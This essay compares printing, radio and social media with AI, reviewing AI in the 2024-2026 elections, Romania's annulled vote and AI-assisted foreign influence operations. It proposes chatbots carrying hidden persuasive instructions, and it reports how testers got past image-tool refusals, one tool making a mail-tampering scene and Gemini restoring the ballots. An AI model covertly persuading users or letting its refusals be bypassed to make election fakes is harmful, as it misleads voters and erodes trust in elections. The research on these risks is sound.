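A decisive experiment would need the help of a large AI company. It would randomly assign consenting users to different versions of the chatbot they already use, for at least a year, without paying them to discuss any particular topic. One version would be neutral, one would have a mild hidden instruction, one would run on a model post-trained to persuade, and one would be slanted across many subjects. Some users would return to the neutral version halfway through so that researchers could measure how quickly the effects fade, and the company could count from its records how many people in each group cancelled.

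Besides policy, separate surveys would need to cover whether people trust courts and election officials, and what they think their neighbours believe.

The experiment would need roughly 31,000 people to have a margin of error of 0.01 standard deviations either way. That is about twelve times the 2,566 people in the field experiment's main comparison, which had a margin of about 0.035. It is also a tiny share of the users of a service like ChatGPT, which had about 700 million a week by July 2025, as Zu notes.

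Getting participants' consent would be harder than recruiting enough of them. People who know that their chatbot may be trying to persuade them are likely to be warier than ordinary users. Telling them that it may have any of a hundred hidden aims, most of them trivial, might make them less wary. A chatbot that secretly taught thousands of people to distrust election officials could also do the damage the researchers wanted to measure. They could instead have it argue that officials count votes accurately, where that is true, and see whether trust rises, but this would not show how easily a chatbot could lower trust.

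## What earlier media did to political institutions

Eight weeks is too short to show what a new medium does to a society. Printing, radio and the internet have been around much longer, and historians and economists have measured some of their effects on churches, courts, elections and governments. Printing made it cheap to copy texts. Radio reached millions of homes at once, and whoever ran the station chose who spoke. The internet let almost anyone publish without an editor's permission.

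### Printing and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. By 1500 European printers had produced nearly eight million books, and the price of a book eventually fell by about 85%. In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar, attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, which promised buyers relief from punishment for their sins. By 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. In the towns that joined the Reformation, people stopped obeying the pope and the bishops, abolished the privileges of priests and seized Church property.

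Scholars have long disagreed about whether printing caused this. The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who thought printing had changed Europe profoundly, still called the idea that it produced the Reformation "ridiculous". The raw figures in *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) seem to support them, since cities with a press by 1500 were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant than cities without one. But presses were most common in large cities, many of which were in countries such as Italy and Spain that stayed Catholic.

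A comparison within Germany could mislead in the other direction, because a city with many keen readers might have attracted both printers and Protestant preachers. Rubin addressed this by using each city's distance from Mainz. Printers spread outward from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get a press early, for reasons that he argues had nothing to do with religion. He also allowed for a city's size, its politics and its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, the two main centres of the Reformation. He estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. In the version he published in 2014, the estimated effect in 1600 is 29 points or more.

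These estimates depend on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing. Mainz is on the Rhine, near several self-governing cities, so its neighbours may have differed from distant cities in ways that Rubin's controls missed. The decline over the century makes sense, though, because by 1600 presses had spread to many more places and politics had become more important in deciding which cities stayed Protestant.

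Luther also influenced people in person. *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020) used his letters, his journeys and his students' home towns up to the end of 1522 to trace his ties to 300 towns and cities in the Holy Roman Empire. Of those with at least one tie, 36% were Protestant by 1530, compared with 6% of the rest. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the towns. After allowing for these, including whether a town had a press and whether it had printed Luther's works, the study found that a tie was associated with a chance of conversion 12 percentage points higher.

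Luther didn't choose his contacts at random, so some of these towns may already have sympathised with him. But the result fits what historians know about how towns converted. A few educated priests usually preached the new ideas, and the town council then had to decide whether to risk the emperor's anger. A councillor could learn Luther's opinions from a pamphlet, but a preacher he knew could more easily convince him that acting on them was worth the danger.

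What the presses printed also mattered. The Church was one of the printers' best early customers and had them print indulgences, which Luther attacked. Of the German-speaking cities that printed religious pamphlets before 1530, 43% became Protestant, compared with 30% of the others, although this gap could be due to chance. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, found that competition between printers helped predict what a city's presses produced, and that cities with more Protestant printing changed their institutions more. The results were similar for changes in competition caused by printers' deaths, which presumably had little to do with local religion.

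Germany may also have been unusual. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that printed books were crucial there, where Luther's supporters dominated the presses, but question whether they were crucial elsewhere. Printing probably helped the revolt spread much faster, but it was less decisive in countries where a strong ruler opposed the Reformation or, as in England, imposed it.

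### Witch-hunting manuals

Europeans had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on a large scale. Between about 1450 and 1750, courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Harari cites this as evidence that making information cheaper to publish doesn't necessarily spread the truth. In 1487 the German friar Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for witch-hunters. He argued that witches were conspiring with the devil against Christian society and urged ordinary judges to use torture and accept hearsay as evidence. Printers had issued 28 editions by 1650.

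The courts suffered something closer to capture than to collapse. Judges still heard cases and people still obeyed them, but the verdicts now served a false story. Kramer only had to persuade judges and city councils, not the general public, most of whom couldn't read his Latin.

The evidence that his book caused trials is weaker than the evidence on the Reformation. Across 553 cities in central Europe, a city's odds of holding its first witch trial were about 30% higher after a decade with roughly three new editions than after a decade with one. But the number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so the book's influence can't be separated from that of other changes at the time, such as an imperial law code of 1532 that made harmful magic a capital crime. Cities near the presses that printed the book were also no more likely to hold trials, as they should have been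 if the book was responsible.

Trials in neighbouring cities and trade links with well-connected cities were better predictors. Judges seem to have waited until others like them had acted. Local government may have mattered too. Cities in the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance run by merchants, had 82% lower odds of starting trials than other cities, although they were also farther from the main religious conflicts.

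### German radio before and after Hitler took control

German radio is a better test of how much control of a medium matters, because control changed hands suddenly. Broadcasters mostly avoided politics until 1929, when the elected government of the Weimar Republic began using radio to oppose a right-wing campaign against war reparations. For the next three years, political programmes favoured the government, and the Nazis got almost no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he gave 16 radio speeches in the five weeks before the March election.

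*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares voting in districts with strong and weak radio signals. The researchers calculated signal strength from the location and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. In September 1930, the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, and the researchers estimate that they would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933, the Nazis won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio.

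This evidence is unusually convincing because radio's effect reversed, and it began to help the Nazis as soon as they controlled it. Districts with good reception were more urban and better off, so a single comparison might have shown only that such places disliked the Nazis, but that dislike wouldn't explain the reversal.

Both effects were modest. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.2% in 1930 even though radio was against them, because the Depression was discrediting their opponents. In March 1933 the Nazis and their nationalist allies together won 51.9%. Without the 2.9 points from radio they might have narrowly missed a majority, unless those voters had chosen the allies instead. But the government had already suspended civil liberties and was arresting Communist leaders, so falling short might not have stopped Hitler.

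Later radio propaganda had opposite effects in different towns. Where antisemitism had deep roots, better reception led to more deportations of Jews, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and to more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. One sign of deep roots was that townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death, six centuries earlier. In towns where Jews had lived without such hostility, better reception reduced both deportations and letters. Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts changed some people's attitudes. Broadcasts that only signalled that nobody would punish attacks on Jews shouldn't have reduced hostility anywhere.

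In the second half of 1932, the Weimar government brought the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry. This made Hitler's task easier, because his government inherited a centralised system within months. Keeping extremists off the air had protected the republic only while its supporters controlled the stations.

### The dispute over Rwandan radio

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) is the best-known example of a radio station inciting mass killing. Hutu extremists with close ties to the Rwandan government founded it in 1993. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM's presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsi and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people.

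*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) attributes about 51,000 participants in the 1994 Rwandan genocide, or 10% of the total, to broadcasts by the radio station RTLM, which called for killing Tutsi. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in an almost random pattern, so the study compared the number of people later prosecuted for taking part in villages with good and poor reception. Reception of another station, which didn't call for killing, had no effect.

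Much of the influence was indirect. He estimates that the broadcasts drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in the villages they reached, and another 16,000 through their effects on neighbouring villages. Interviews with killers suggest this happened because the station persuaded a small number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that a signal in a village is a poor measure of who listened. About 34% of households owned a radio, but on Yanagizawa-Drott's figures only about 20% of people had reception. Rwandans listened together in bars and markets and may have carried radios to hillside fields, where reception was better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found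 that reception did not help predict the number of prosecutions in villages left out of the calculation.

These objections are better reasons to doubt the exact figure than to think the station had no effect. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages would normally make the effect look too small. Even if the broadcasts caused 10% of the violence, knowing which villages had good reception might do little to help predict it, because villages differed in so many other ways. But Danning points out that terrain may have affected where people lived as well as what they could hear, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

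The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that RTLM directly started the violence in most places or mobilised most of the killers. He interviewed 210 confessed perpetrators and found that local people had recruited most of them. The most extreme broadcasts also came after most of the killing. But in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) he accepts that radio had "marginal and conditional effects" and set off some attacks, particularly around the capital. He and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to, since an estimate of 10% leaves 90% of the violence to other causes.

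Extremists already controlled the Rwandan state when the worst broadcasts began. The most effective message from the radio station RTLM may have been that the authorities would not punish people for killing Tutsi. This was true, and listeners had good reason to believe it because the prime minister spoke on the station. An unknown broadcaster couldn't have made the same promise credible.

After the genocide, the new government used radio to play down ethnic differences. Blouin and Mukand (2019) also used the differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills, and found that people exposed to these broadcasts trusted members of the other ethnic group more and were more willing to meet them. The same medium could therefore help rebuild trust, although a government was again choosing the message.

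### The "War of the Worlds" panic

Some frightening stories about radio were inaccurate. On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast a play about a Martian invasion, which Orson Welles and his actors performed partly as news bulletins. Newspapers reported mass hysteria. In 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that 6 million people had heard the play and more than 1 million of them had been frightened. Later writers have often repeated these numbers as fact, as *Radio in the Rwandan Genocide* does.

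Cantril relied on a survey taken weeks after the broadcast. About 28% of listeners said they had thought the play was news, and about 70% of those said it had frightened or disturbed them. Applied to an audience of 6 million, those percentages give about 1.2 million frightened or disturbed people. But by the time of the survey, many would have read about the supposed panic, which may have changed how they remembered the evening. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow point to a ratings company's telephone survey of 5,000 households that night, in which only 2% said they were listening to Welles. Listeners could also have felt disturbed for a few minutes without running into the street.

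Pooley and Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio was taking their advertising. Claims about AI's power to persuade deserve similar scrutiny, whether they come from AI companies' competitors or from the companies themselves, which want their products to look powerful.

Still, fake news bulletins can cause harm. In 1949 a station in Quito, Ecuador, broadcast its own version of the play. When listeners learned that there was no invasion, an angry crowd set fire to the station's building, and at least six people died. Anger at being deceived seems to have caused more of the damage than fear of an invasion.

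### Mobile internet and confidence in governments

Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers on German radio, later studied mobile internet with Sergei Guriev and Nikita Melnikov. Their 2021 study combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of 3G mobile coverage as it expanded between 2008 and 2017. As coverage grew, people's approval of their governments fell, but only where governments didn't censor the internet. The effect was stronger where they censored the traditional press.

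Phone companies don't choose where to build networks at random, so the researchers also used differences in lightning frequency to check their main result. Frequent lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of networks, but has no obvious connection with how people feel about their government. The check supported the result, which makes the causal evidence fairly strong.

Approval can fall even when institutions aren't eroding. In 2016 the Panama Papers, a leak of documents from a law firm, revealed the hidden wealth of many politicians and officials. Afterwards, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their governments as corrupt, in many cases because they had learned the truth. But among Europe's opposition parties, the spread of 3G helped only the populist ones, which attacked the whole political establishment.

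### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Experiments on social media have found much smaller effects. Around the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking of posts with a newest-first feed for three months. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for about 23,000 Facebook users. Both changes altered what people read, but neither had a measurable effect on political polarisation.

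Hunt Allcott and colleagues went further in an experiment with about 35,000 people, paying some users to leave Facebook or Instagram altogether for the six weeks before the vote. Those who left were less politically active, mainly online, but leaving barely changed how much people disliked the other party or whether they thought the election was legitimate.

These results count against the idea that a few weeks of social media can turn an ordinary user against elections. They are weaker evidence about what the platforms have done to politics over many years. When one person leaves Facebook, her friends, her newspaper and her representatives in Congress keep reacting to it. The study of mobile internet compared whole regions, so it could detect such indirect effects, which may be one reason it found a larger effect. Meta had also made temporary changes to limit false news around the election,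 so the normal feeds in these experiments may have contained less of it than usual.

More targeted changes can have some effect. In an experiment on X during the 2024 campaign, reported in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that were hostile to the other party or to democracy up or down in people's feeds. After ten days, this had changed feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which is a small effect, though over a short period.

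In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy. They found that digital media tended to increase political participation and knowledge, most clearly in autocracies and new democracies. They also found links with lower trust, more populism and more polarisation, particularly in established democracies. Most of the studies were correlational, but the pattern is plausible because people whose government controls the press have the most to learn from uncensored digital media.

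### How long institutions took to adapt

Societies adapted to earlier media, as people who are not worried about AI often say, but it took them anywhere from a few years to more than two centuries.

| Medium | Start | Later settlement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in the Holy Roman Empire | About 1450 | Peace of Augsburg lets rulers choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism (1555) | About 105 years |
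| Printing in England | 1476 | Parliament lets the licensing of books before publication lapse (1695) | 219 years |
| Radio in Britain | 1922 | The BBC becomes a public corporation under a royal charter (1927) | 5 years |
| Radio in Germany | 1923 | West Germany has regional public broadcasters that the government doesn't run (1949) | 26 years |
| Social media in Europe | 2004 (Facebook) | The European Union's Digital Services Act applies in full (2024) | 20 years |

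The dates are partly a matter of choice, since none of these settlements was complete. The Peace of Augsburg left out Calvinists, and Germany fell into a far worse religious war in 1618. German radio got its safeguards only after a dictatorship and a world war. Institutions eventually adapted, but that doesn't show that the damage in the meantime was small.

Authorities often responded to a new medium first by trying to control it. The Holy Roman Emperor banned Luther's writings in 1521, and from 1559 the popes published lists of forbidden books. These measures protected rulers and the Church more than readers, and they worked badly wherever printers could move to a friendlier town.

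Radio was easier to regulate because the number of usable frequencies was limited. In 1927 the United States set up a commission to license stations, after broadcasters had drowned one another out. Britain and Germany both put radio under public control, but Britain gave its broadcaster some independence from ministers. Germany put its stations under a ministry, which let a new chancellor take them over within days. After the Second World War, the Western Allies insisted on regional broadcasters that no single government could control.

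Professional norms helped too. In 1923, about 90 years after cheap mass newspapers appeared, American newspaper editors adopted a code that called for truthfulness and impartiality. Norms can change much faster when a few companies run the whole medium. Within weeks of Welles's radio play, CBS promised not to use simulated news bulletins again where they might cause alarm.

AI has something in common with both printing and radio. A handful of companies run the most popular chatbots, so regulators could quickly set rules for them, but a government could just as quickly take control of them. Anyone can copy and run models with freely available weights, as printers could copy Luther's pamphlets. Licensing the big companies wouldn't stop someone from using one of these models to run fake accounts.

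### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Much of what people fear about AI has happened before. Printing made it much cheaper to spread a message, and radio let one owner decide what millions of people heard. The clearest differences between AI and these earlier media are in conversation, invented people, privacy and speed.

Earlier mass media couldn't answer their audiences' questions or objections, so movements also needed people who could. The Reformation relied on preachers as well as Luther's pamphlets, and Rwandan extremists relied on local recruiters as well as radio. A chatbot can answer objections, but it can't do everything these people did. A preacher who defied the emperor shared the danger with his congregation, and a militia leader could threaten people who stayed at home.

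Writers used invented people to influence opinion long before AI. Between 1515 and 1517, German scholars published the *Letters of Obscure Men*, fake letters that made their conservative opponents look like fools. But human authors had to write every letter, and the supposed writers never replied to anyone. The personas in an AI swarm could talk with their readers for months and agree with one another in public. If judges held witch trials partly because other judges had done so, a false impression of what one's peers are doing might be more dangerous than a false argument.

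A slanted chatbot is harder to catch than a slanted radio station because its answers are private. The Nazis' opponents could hear Hitler's speeches, and historians can still count them. A chatbot's answers differ from one user to the next, and outsiders see few of them. But privacy also deprives chatbots of one of radio's strengths. A German who heard Hitler in March 1933 knew that millions of others were listening, and could infer something about what his neighbours might soon do. A chatbot user usually cannot infer this from a private answer.

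AI has also spread faster than radio did. Ten years after regular broadcasting began in Germany, about a third of households had a radio. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users less than three years after its launch. At that speed, a 20-year delay in regulation, like Europe's with social media, would leave several generations of AI systems without settled rules.

In the print and radio cases, the medium had the most influence when people with power or local standing took up its message, as town councils, judges and militia leaders did. If AI also depends on such people, its influence should be greatest where they already want what it promotes. If fake personas can replace them, the history of print and radio is a poor guide to AI's influence. Researchers could test this by placing AI personas with harmless aims in consenting online communities for several months and comparing their influence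 with that of members whom others know in person.

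## What AI has done in elections so far

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. Dozens of countries were about to hold national elections, and almost anyone could fake a candidate's voice in minutes. Since then, campaigns in many countries have used AI, foreign governments have used it covertly, and a Romanian court has mentioned it in a ruling that annulled a presidential election.

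### The 2024 elections

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters so that the government could not punish the real ones.

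Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The most famous deceptive case was a phone call that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A hired impersonator could have recorded the same message. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million.

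The News Literacy Project documented misinformation about the American election and found seven times as many fakes made without AI as with it. In India, somebody simply cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

WIRED could list only the cases that somebody had noticed. A similar German Marshall Fund list that began a few months earlier has 133 entries. The cost estimates show that nobody needed AI to make these fakes, but they don't show that the fakes had no effect.

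Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified only 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, but said there was too little data on how voters had responded. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) also concluded that AI did not define the American campaign.

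One reason may be that many campaigners had little wish to deceive anyone. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews in India and Taiwan, found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because getting caught deceiving people could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won the presidency in a campaign that showed him as a likeable AI-drawn cartoon, which voters could not have mistaken for a photograph.

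### Why Romania annulled its presidential election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election, with 22.94% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount after a losing candidate complained, and on 2 December it confirmed the result. Two days later the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round, the court unanimously annulled the whole election and ordered a new one.

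The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32* (2024) gives three main reasons, all of which rely on the intelligence notes:

- one candidate had received aggressive promotion that exploited social media algorithms and got around election law;
- material promoting him lacked the labels that the law requires on election advertising;
- he had reported spending nothing, which did not fit the scale of his campaign.

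According to Stiripesurse's *Constitutional Court of Romania annuls entire electoral process in presidential elections*, the notes put spending on Georgescu's TikTok campaign at one million euros. The notes also described attacks by a state-sponsored group on computer systems that supported the election and called Romania a target of aggressive Russian operations.

In the ruling, the judges described influence on voters before they voted. They did not find that officials miscounted any votes, although *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) uses the phrase "vote rigging" in an English summary.

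AI is a small part of the ruling. The judges refer to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign, but they don't identify any AI-made video, message or account. They may have meant TikTok's recommendation system, which is a kind of AI, or automated accounts. The published evidence is mostly about undeclared money, missing labels and a platform's algorithm, although the case often appears in lists of elections that AI disrupted.

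The judges also did not estimate how many votes the promotion won for Georgescu. He received more than 2 million votes and finished about 350,000 ahead of the third-placed candidate. The promotion could have put him in the second round if it brought him more than 350,000 votes, or somewhat fewer if his rivals would otherwise have got them. It may well have made the difference, but nobody has shown that it did.

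The source of the money is also disputed. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had found that the National Liberal Party, which was then in government and had its own candidate, had paid for one TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu. That would not rule out a Russian role in the rest of his promotion.

Lawyers criticised the ruling at once. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called it unprecedented in European constitutional history and pointed out that the same court had refused to annul the first round four days earlier. Secunda TV reported that the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, had no power to review the facts of the case. But the commission said that courts should annul elections only under strict conditions, and not on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders cannot check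 it.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's appeal without examining the evidence in the intelligence notes. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the judges found that the right to free elections he had invoked did not apply because it covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one.

*Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania’s Presidential Election* (Pieńkowski, 2024) notes that the Constitutional Court had not barred Georgescu from standing again. The electoral authorities barred him in March 2025. In May the centrist Nicușor Dan won the new election, and the defeated nationalist, George Simion, conceded. Simion then asked the court to annul this result too, citing foreign interference and the precedent set the year before, but the judges refused.

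The court said it wanted to restore citizens' trust in the legitimacy of their authorities. If hidden money did get Georgescu into the second round, the annulment may have prevented a kind of capture. But more than 2 million people also learned that their votes had not counted, because of evidence they could not fully see, and that could plausibly have eroded their trust.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

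American campaigns rarely used AI in their advertisements in 2024 but used it often in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, searched for these advertisements by checking for AI labels, following news reports, and looking for images that looked AI-generated. It published its counts during 2026.

| Published | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | Share with an AI label |
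|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that tracking of AI-generated political ads found less than $50,000 of spending in the whole 2024 campaign. A later count found $187 million of spending in the 2026 midterms and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published nine days after the vote.

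These are probably undercounts. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that no federal rule requires a label and that AI is often hard to spot. But the figures may also overstate AI's importance, because they mostly measure the cost of showing the advertisements. If a party spends $2 million broadcasting an advertisement in which AI drew the background, the whole $2 million counts, though the party might have spent as much on one without AI. The total is also a small share of political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put all such spending at almost $3 billion by 9 August, and the AI advertisements found by early September came to less than 3% of that.

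Some advertisements mixed real and invented material. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a lifelike video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out social media posts he had written years before. Talarico had never read the posts to a camera, and the video also added approving comments such as "So true". The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in the lower corner, according to The Express Tribune (2026). A viewer who missed the label would think he had chosen to repeat and praise his old posts during the campaign. A group called Citizens for Sanity went further and showed him proclaiming that Jesus was "a radical feminist" in scenes that never took place, according to PolitiFact.

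In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026), Republicans said they used AI because it was cheaper and easier than filming. Some operatives feared that voters would dismiss the results as "AI slop" or decide that the campaign was dishonest. Greenwood cites a survey in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something, though seeing such a video might not change how they vote.

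A few months earlier, another kind of AI campaigner had appeared on TikTok. The New York Times counted at least 304 accounts whose attractive AI-made presenters praised Trump while talking about abortion, pop culture or the war in Iran, according to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026). Many of the accounts soon vanished. Trump reposted content from at least one, which must have given it a far larger audience than a new account normally reaches. The accounts resembled a crude version of synthetic consensus, but the count doesn't show whether one operator ran them or whether viewers thought the presenters were real supporters.

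### What chatbots said and drew

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested whether popular AI tools would help spread lies about the vote itself (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The researchers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, based on real posts by election deniers. None endorsed the claims, even when the researchers pressed them, though they made some smaller errors. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

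Image and video tools were much less restrictive. Every one tested produced convincing fakes, such as a scene of a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box or an official-looking memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to identify these fakes as AI-made, even when they had produced the image themselves.

Some refusals were easy to get around. A tool from the video company Runway made a scene of someone tampering with the mail, but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then uploaded the image to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked. By October, ChatGPT was answering such requests with cartoons. But Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's tool produced a fake presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

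These tests show what people could make, but not whether anyone made it or how many voters saw it. Even so, fake images of ballot fraud are more worrying than another attack on a candidate because they damage trust in the vote count, which matters whoever wins.

A chatbot can also unintentionally keep someone from voting. Bode and Groome report an audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton asked AI systems when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. About 92% to 95% of the answers were accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If a voter asks four such questions and each answer independently has a 93% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 75%. Many mistakes will do no harm, but a wrong deadline could keep a person from voting without changing her mind about anything. If Spanish speakers get more wrong answers, they are also more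 likely to lose their vote this way.

### Covert campaigns by foreign governments

Much of the evidence on influence operations comes from AI companies' reports, because the companies can see what people ask their models to write. In May 2024, OpenAI described its first five cases, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material that stays within one online community, to 6, for material that leads to a policy change or other real-world action. Ben Nimmo, who invented the scale and led OpenAI's investigation, told LAist that AI helped operators write more and translate better, but did not help them reach people in a believable way.

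Later operators used AI for more of the work. KPBS (2025) reported that one network from China wrote posts and replies to them, apparently to make the posts look popular, and had ChatGPT draft an internal performance review of its operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically. The accounts also invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage a real influencer to criticise the United States. A banned operator can also switch suppliers. The Russian group in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) had returned after an earlier ban and was making its videos with other companies' tools.

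By 2026 some operators were trying to reach an audience by posing as trusted institutions. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself a community of experts based in Israel. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's website listed scholars who had died before it was founded, and one woman who didn't know it was using her name. The institute denied being a front.

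In October OpenAI reported that Iranian operators had invented seven journalists, with biographies, and used ChatGPT to write articles under their names. Real news outlets, mostly small or medium-sized, published almost 100 of the articles. The Record, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), says the operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. It also describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents and ran a research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the Russian operation's claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them.

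These two operations weaken the argument that easily produced writing is useless without an audience, since the operators used it to reach audiences that other people had built. But an article can reach many people without changing what any of them thinks. Suppose each of the 100 Iranian articles had 2,000 readers. The operation would have reached up to 200,000 people, but some would have stopped after the headline, some would already have agreed, and some would have forgotten the article by the next day. Nobody surveyed the actual readers before and after. An official denial suggests that a story worried officials, but it may also have spread the story further.

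The best evidence on what AI does for a propagandist comes from DCWeekly, a pro-Russian site that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied the site before and after it began using AI to rewrite articles. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output roughly doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. The experiment could not show how many ordinary readers the extra articles attracted, because the researchers had asked participants to read the articles.

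The site's best-known success was a false story, published in late 2023, that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. The BBC found that members of Congress repeated it during the debate on further aid. A few well-placed people did more to spread the story than many more articles could have.

### Whether AI changed votes

There is no good evidence that AI changed the result of any election between 2024 and 2026, but an effect large enough to decide a close race could easily go unnoticed.

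Suppose a campaign's AI-made advertisements win over 1 in every 200 voters, or half a percentage point. In a race with a million voters, that is 5,000 votes and changes the margin by 10,000. For a simple experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, researchers would have to show the advertisements to about 157,000 randomly chosen voters, keep them from another 157,000, and find out how all of them voted. The total of about 314,000 people is roughly four times as many as took part in the largest experiment on AI persuasion. Researchers would need fewer people if they knew how each had voted before, but the ballot is secret, so they would still have to rely on what people told them.

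Comparing polls with results wouldn't show whether AI changed votes, since polls often miss by 3 points for other reasons. Checking whether candidates with more AI advertisements did better in 2026 wouldn't show it either. Nearly all of those advertisements came from Republicans, so any effect would be mixed up with everything else that moved voters towards or away from the party that year.

A very large effect, such as a 10-point shift in the places where campaigns used AI most, would probably have stood out. AI's effect on votes in national races has most likely been small or zero. The evidence for this comes less from the election results than from the earlier finding that campaign advertising of any kind rarely changes many votes.

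### Whether AI changed confidence in the count

The 2024 US presidential election was the first with widely available AI. The Pew Research Center found that 88% of voters thought officials had run it well, up from 59% for the 2020 election. The figure rose from 21% to 93% among Trump's voters and fell from 94% to 84% among the Democratic candidate's voters.

People's trust depended heavily on whether their side had won. Swings that large could have hidden a drop of a point or two caused by AI in 2024. Researchers would do better to compare people who had seen fake evidence of fraud with people in the same party who had not.

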